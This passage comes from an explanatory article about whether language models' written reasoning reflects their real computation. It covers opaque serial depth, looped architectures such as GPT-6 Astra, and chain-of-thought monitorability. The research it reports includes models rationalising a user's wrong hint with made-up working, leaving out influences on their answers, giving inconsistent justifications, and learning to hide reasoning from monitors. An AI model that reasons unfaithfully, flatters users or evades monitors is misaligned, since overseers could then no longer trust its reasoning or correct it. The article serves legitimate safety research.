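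A network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output computes in 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 sequential steps. The first hidden layer takes two steps because it multiplies the input by weights and then applies a simple function. The second takes four. Each neuron multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time, adds the products in pairs over two rounds, and applies the function. The output takes three steps, one for multiplication and two for addition.

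The count restarts each time a language model writes a token, because people can read that token. The table gives upper limits for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length.

| Model | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

Longer texts raise the limit only slightly, by 20 operations for each doubling of length in the largest model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates somewhat looser limits automatically. It gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, although both use a similar number of parameters per token. They infer that mixture-of-experts designs are probably shallower, but their example also had only 28 layers, so the gap may not be due entirely to the experts.

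Changes in architecture can matter far more. By the same count, running a block eight times multiplies its contribution to the limit by eight. If a model feeds its hidden states back to itself instead of writing tokens, the limit grows with the number of states it feeds back, assuming nobody can interpret them. If a model has an unreadable memory that persists across conversations, the size of the network no longer sets any limit.

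These figures describe how much sequential computation a design permits. A trained model may use much less, as the weak dependence between upper layers in Llama suggests. Each operation is also far smaller than a reasoning step, and the number of reasoning steps a design allows depends on the method. For example, joining links in parallel takes few rounds even for a long chain, so a design with a low limit may still handle some long chains.

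### Reports about GPT-6 Astra

Most published work on looped language models concerns small, openly available ones. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would use recurrent depth. A later TechCrunch article, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), described Astra's use of the technique as limited. TechCrunch also quoted a reply from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who said that preserving and using the monitoring of written reasoning was a core goal of the company's research. In the quoted reply, he neither confirmed nor denied that Astra repeats its layers.

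The critics quoted in the article were worried mostly about future models. Buck Shlegeris, head of the safety organisation Redwood Research, did not know whether Astra's reasoning was much harder to monitor than that of earlier models, but pointed out that OpenAI could greatly increase the recurrence. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, feared that later models might reason almost entirely in their hidden states.

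The quoted account doesn't include which layers Astra repeats, how many times they run or what passes between runs. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the repeated runs perform successive reasoning steps or refine one prediction. They also can't calculate Astra's opaque serial depth, even though the program Brown-Cohen and colleagues released for this needs only a model's architecture, not its trained weights.

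## Does written reasoning follow the order of the computation behind it?

A language model that writes out its reasoning computes in two orders, layer by layer within a forward pass and token by token from one pass to the next:

$$y_t = f(x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the token written at step $t$, and $f$ is one forward pass followed by the choice of a token. An 80-layer model that answers immediately runs 80 layers in sequence. If it writes 100 tokens of reasoning first, its answer can depend on 101 passes in sequence, or 8,080 layers.

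Once a model has written "3 + 4 = 7", every layer of the next pass can use the 7, even if the addition took place in a late layer. This helps explain a result from Balesni and colleagues, who taught models invented facts. The models could usually combine two of the facts when they wrote out their reasoning, but not when they answered without writing it out.

Besides the written tokens, a later pass can use attention to read the hidden states at earlier positions, which may hold results that never appear in the text. A model could compute 14 while reading (3 + 4) × 2, keep it in its hidden states, and then write "3 + 4 = 7, and 7 × 2 = 14" because worked solutions usually look like that. The written steps would be correct and in a sensible order, but the model would not have used them to reach the answer.

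Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. Experiments can test whether a model uses its written steps to reach an answer or computes the answer before writing them. If the answer depends on the steps, changing a step should change the answer, and a model forced to answer without them should often fail. If the model computes the answer first, it should give the same answer without the steps, and changing the internal state that holds the answer should change the text. Many cases probably fall in between, with the model favoring an answer early and the written steps strengthening or reversing that preference.

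### Reading the answer before the first word

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for answers that models had settled in advance. They gave yes-or-no questions to five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the residual stream at the colon, before the model had written anything. They averaged the states that preceded a final "yes" and those that preceded a final "no", and used the difference as a probe:

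$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

On new questions, they measured how closely the state at the colon aligned with $w$. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B. The last column is the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Accuracy without written reasoning | Accuracy with it | Probe score at the colon |
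|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging statements about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe was most accurate on tasks where writing out the reasoning helped the model least. On logical deduction, it scored only 0.69 to 0.78 for the other four models, so evidently much of the answer forms while the model writes. On anachronisms, the probe seems to have detected the model's answer rather than the truth, since Gemma got about 12% of the questions wrong and a probe for the truth would have failed to predict those wrong answers.

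The researchers then altered the written reasoning for questions that the models had answered correctly. When they replaced it with three dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The largest exception was Gemma 2 9B on sport, at 52%. When they instead inserted a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on anachronisms, the task where written reasoning had helped least. A model can therefore reach an answer early, without needing the text, and misleading text can still override that answer.

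To test whether the direction $w$ affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the hidden states at one layer while the model wrote. This changed answers more often than adding a random direction of the same length, particularly in the two largest models. The text often changed too. In one example, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and drew the wrong conclusion from that. In other cases, the premises were still true but the conclusion no longer followed from them. With stronger steering, more of the text became incoherent.

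The invented premises are stronger evidence that an answer can come before its justification than the cases where true premises led to a conclusion that didn't follow. If steering had only made "yes" more likely at the last moment, the earlier reasoning should have stayed the same, as it did in those cases. But the researchers steered at every token the model wrote, not just at the colon, so the experiment doesn't prove that the state at the colon normally controls everything after it. Yes-or-no questions also make early answers likely, because a model can lean toward one option before it has worked anything out. In a model trained to reason at length, steering along either direction rarely changed the answer.

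### The sentence that settles the answer

On harder problems, an answer may depend on only the first part of the written reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. They excluded problems that a model could solve without reasoning, and those where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 50 percentage points.

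Let $p_i$ be the model's confidence in its answer after sentence $i$. The commitment boundary $i^*$ is the sentence that raises it most:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to the MATH-500 problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so one sentence usually took the model from no firm answer to its final one. The position of this sentence depended more on the model than on the task. Gemma reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning and gpt-oss after 43% to 68%. The text after it often included phrases that introduce doubt or a further check, but the answer hardly ever changed.

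Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in gpt-oss's reasoning on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by adding or subtracting up to 5. In one condition, they altered numbers up to the boundary and removed everything after it. In the other, they kept the whole text and altered only numbers after the boundary. The table gives the share of answers that stayed the same.

| Share of numbers altered | Up to the boundary | After the boundary |
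|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The written steps before the boundary clearly matter. Many solutions contained one or more confident guesses that the model later dropped, and these solutions were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. When the model solved the same problem twice, it tended to make the same wrong guesses at about the same points. This looks much more like working through a problem than justifying an answer chosen in advance.

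The researchers call the steps after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that they don't affect the answer. That is a little too strong, because altering half the later numbers changed 28% of answers. A check that finds no mistake also leaves the answer unchanged, but nobody can know beforehand that it will find none. If a check had overturned a confident guess, the boundary would usually have come later, so the method tends to count checks that change the answer as reasoning and checks that don't as surplus.

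Forcing an answer may also make the boundary appear too early. A model interrupted one easy step before the end can complete that step in the forward passes that produce the forced answer. The test therefore shows when the model can produce the answer if forced, which may be before it has computed the answer in the original run. Patchscopes has a similar problem, because it can add a lookup that the original run had not yet done.

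The researchers trained a small probe to detect the boundary from the hidden states and end the reasoning there. On MATH-500, this typically cut the text by 35% for gpt-oss, 48% for Qwen and 55% for Gemma, with little loss of accuracy. On other sets of problems, the cuts ranged from 6% to 55%. The Gemma probe that achieved the 55% cut on MATH-500 fired too early in 16% of solutions and failed to fire in 25% of those where it should have.

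### Choosing the last word of a line first

When writing rhymed verse, a model can settle on a later part of its text before an earlier one. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Although the model predicts one token at a time, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line.

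When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at that position, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they activated features for "green" instead, it wrote a line that ended in "green". In a test on 25 poems, Claude ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. It also chose the words in between to suit the ending. For example, the "rabbit" features contributed to the choice of "like", which sets up the comparison.

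The model therefore computes the last word of the line early, before it writes the words leading up to it. The causal mask allows this because every later position can attend to the plan stored at the line break. The same arrangement would let a model hold the conclusion of an argument while it writes the premises. It remains uncertain how common such planning is in other models, since Nanda's team failed to reproduce a rhyme experiment in Qwen 3.6 27B.

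### Working backwards from a hint

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backward from a suggested answer to a step that came earlier in its written reasoning. They asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and told it they had done the calculation by hand and got 4. Claude can't compute such a cosine without a tool. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied by 5, and agreed that the answer was 4.

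Claude's written working goes from 0.8 to 4, but the traced computation started with the 4 from the user's hint. Claude used that 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5 to work backward to 0.8, an intermediate value that would lead to the user's answer. The true cosine is about 0.755, which gives 3, so the hint led Claude to a wrong answer with plausible working.

The researchers compared this with an easier problem that replaced the cosine with the square root of 0.64. Claude again wrote 0.8, but the features showed it working out the root from the number in the question. A reader couldn't tell from the two similar written solutions that the dependency ran in opposite directions. When the researchers gave the cosine problem without a hint, Claude still wrote a value, but they found no sign that it had calculated it.

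These cases go further than Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59, because the misleading steps were in the working itself rather than in an explanation given after the answer. But they are single examples, and tracing features takes too much effort to show how often written working is misleading in this way.

### How often models leave out what influenced them

Anthropic researchers measured a related problem on a larger scale in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They asked models each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint towards a particular answer. Some hints were remarks that a professor favoured the answer. In others, the answer appeared in data attached to the question. The researchers then took the questions where the hint had changed the model's answer to the hinted one, and checked whether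 the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint than when it mentioned it. Both models were less likely to mention hints on the harder of two sets of questions.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used ordinary questions with no hints. They asked models to compare two things in both directions, for example whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. Unless the two are equal, one answer should be yes and the other no. Some models consistently gave the same answer to both questions, with a plausible argument each time. They might give a river one length in the first argument and a different length in the second. The researchers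 think a bias towards yes or no settled the answer, and the models then stated facts to fit it.

| Model | Share of question pairs with this pattern |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

The researchers used about 4,800 pairs, so the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from about two of them.

This 0.04% and the 25% from the Anthropic study can both be right, because they are shares of different things. Anthropic's figure is a share of the answers that a hint had already changed, so something outside the reasoning is known to have had an effect in every case. Arcuschin and colleagues counted contradictions among all pairs, and their method would miss a biased model whose bias happens to favour the right answers, so their figures are better read as a minimum.

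Neither study observed the order of computation directly. A model that doesn't mention a hint may have settled on the hinted answer before writing, as Claude did with the cosine. Or it may have started without an answer and given slightly more weight to arguments for the hinted option at each step. In that case, the model would have needed the written steps to reach its answer, but they would have omitted the hint's influence. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to combine the hints with tests such as those of Cox and colleagues or Scalena and colleagues to see whether the hinted answer is already decodable at the start.

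### When a model can't do without the text

Many of these failures come from questions that a model can answer without writing anything. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that sufficiently hard problems differ because they require more steps than a transformer's layers can provide, so the model must use the text as working memory. They distinguish this necessity from a tendency to reason in writing, which a model may have even when it could solve the problem without it.

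In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier experiments in which models had used a hint without mentioning it, but changed the hint so that the models had to calculate the answer from it. The models then wrote out the calculation, which exposed their use of the hint. They could learn to hide what they were doing, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated training against the system checking them.

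This also explains why harder questions did not make reasoning more faithful in the Anthropic study. Faithfulness depends on the difficulty of the method the model actually uses, and copying a professor's answer from the hint needs no working memory, however hard the question is.

The results on settled answers fit the argument well, because Cox and colleagues' probe did worst on the task where the models most needed to write out their reasoning.

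The argument has two limits. First, it implies that some text must carry the intermediate results, but not that the text carries them in the words a reader would expect. In principle, a model could encode them in phrases that seem to be about something else. OpenAI looked for this in GPT-6 Astra and reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it found no evidence of it. Second, which problems are "sufficiently hard" depends on the model. A problem that one model can solve only in writing may need no writing in its successor. Opaque serial depth limits how much a design can compute between tokens, but it does not determine how much of that capacity a model will learn to use in training.

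### Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra

By late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were reporting that their newest models could do much more without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without reasoning through them in its chain of thought. The widely available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the finding matters beyond the organisations with access to Mythos. Lindsey gives the loss of visible reasoning as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more work into reading models' internal states directly.

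OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly reports that, with written reasoning switched off, Astra could complete a much wider range of tasks than earlier models. Some of these tasks required an immediate numerical answer, so Astra could not have written its working elsewhere in its output. The card also cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which suggest that the length of task the model can complete without written reasoning, measured by the time a person would need, may have grown about tenfold.

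OpenAI also measured monitorability, which is how well an observer can work out what a model did from what it wrote. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read Astra's reasoning and answered questions about its behaviour, such as whether a hint had influenced an answer, which steps it had taken in a mathematical problem, or whether it had cheated on a coding task. The score combines the share of real cases that the monitor detects with the share of innocent cases that it correctly clears:

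$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

A monitor that detects 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

Astra's reasoning scored lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. Most of the gap came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and was more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, the gap narrowed as the texts grew longer, and in three sets of tests it largely closed. This is roughly what Korbak and colleagues would predict, since a model that can do more without writing needs to write less, and the long reasoning it still produces is more likely to contribute to its answer. But the models determined how much they wrote, so the comparison doesn't prove that longer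 reasoning improves monitoring.

In a set of health questions called Patient Opinion, testers changed the prompt in a way that shifted Astra's answers, but even its longer reasoning often gave a rationale that seemed independent of the change. This resembles the unmentioned hints in Anthropic's experiment. However, Astra's final answers to the same questions acknowledged the change more often than its predecessor's did. Across the tests as a whole, a monitor given only actions and final answers also did better with Astra than with the older model. Information that a model leaves out of its reasoning may therefore still appear elsewhere in its output.

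A drop in monitorability is weak evidence about whether written reasoning follows the order of the computation. An empty chain of thought, for example, has no order to compare with the computation. Whatever steps the model took happened inside its forward passes, where they might have followed the order of the problem, combined partial results in parallel, or relied on a stored answer. None of OpenAI's monitorability scores distinguishes between these possibilities.

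Astra runs some of its layers repeatedly, according to Fortune (2026), which could explain why it can do more without writing. OpenAI is fairly sure that architecture did not cause a related change, Astra's much greater ability to follow instructions about what its reasoning should look like. That ability rose during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers, and was correlated with the growth in what Astra could do without writing. The correlation doesn't show what caused that growth or how much the repeated layers contributed to it. The same uncertainty applies to Mythos 5.2, because a model can also gain silent steps by learning to use its existing layers better, as the small transformers did when they learned to perform a second lookup.
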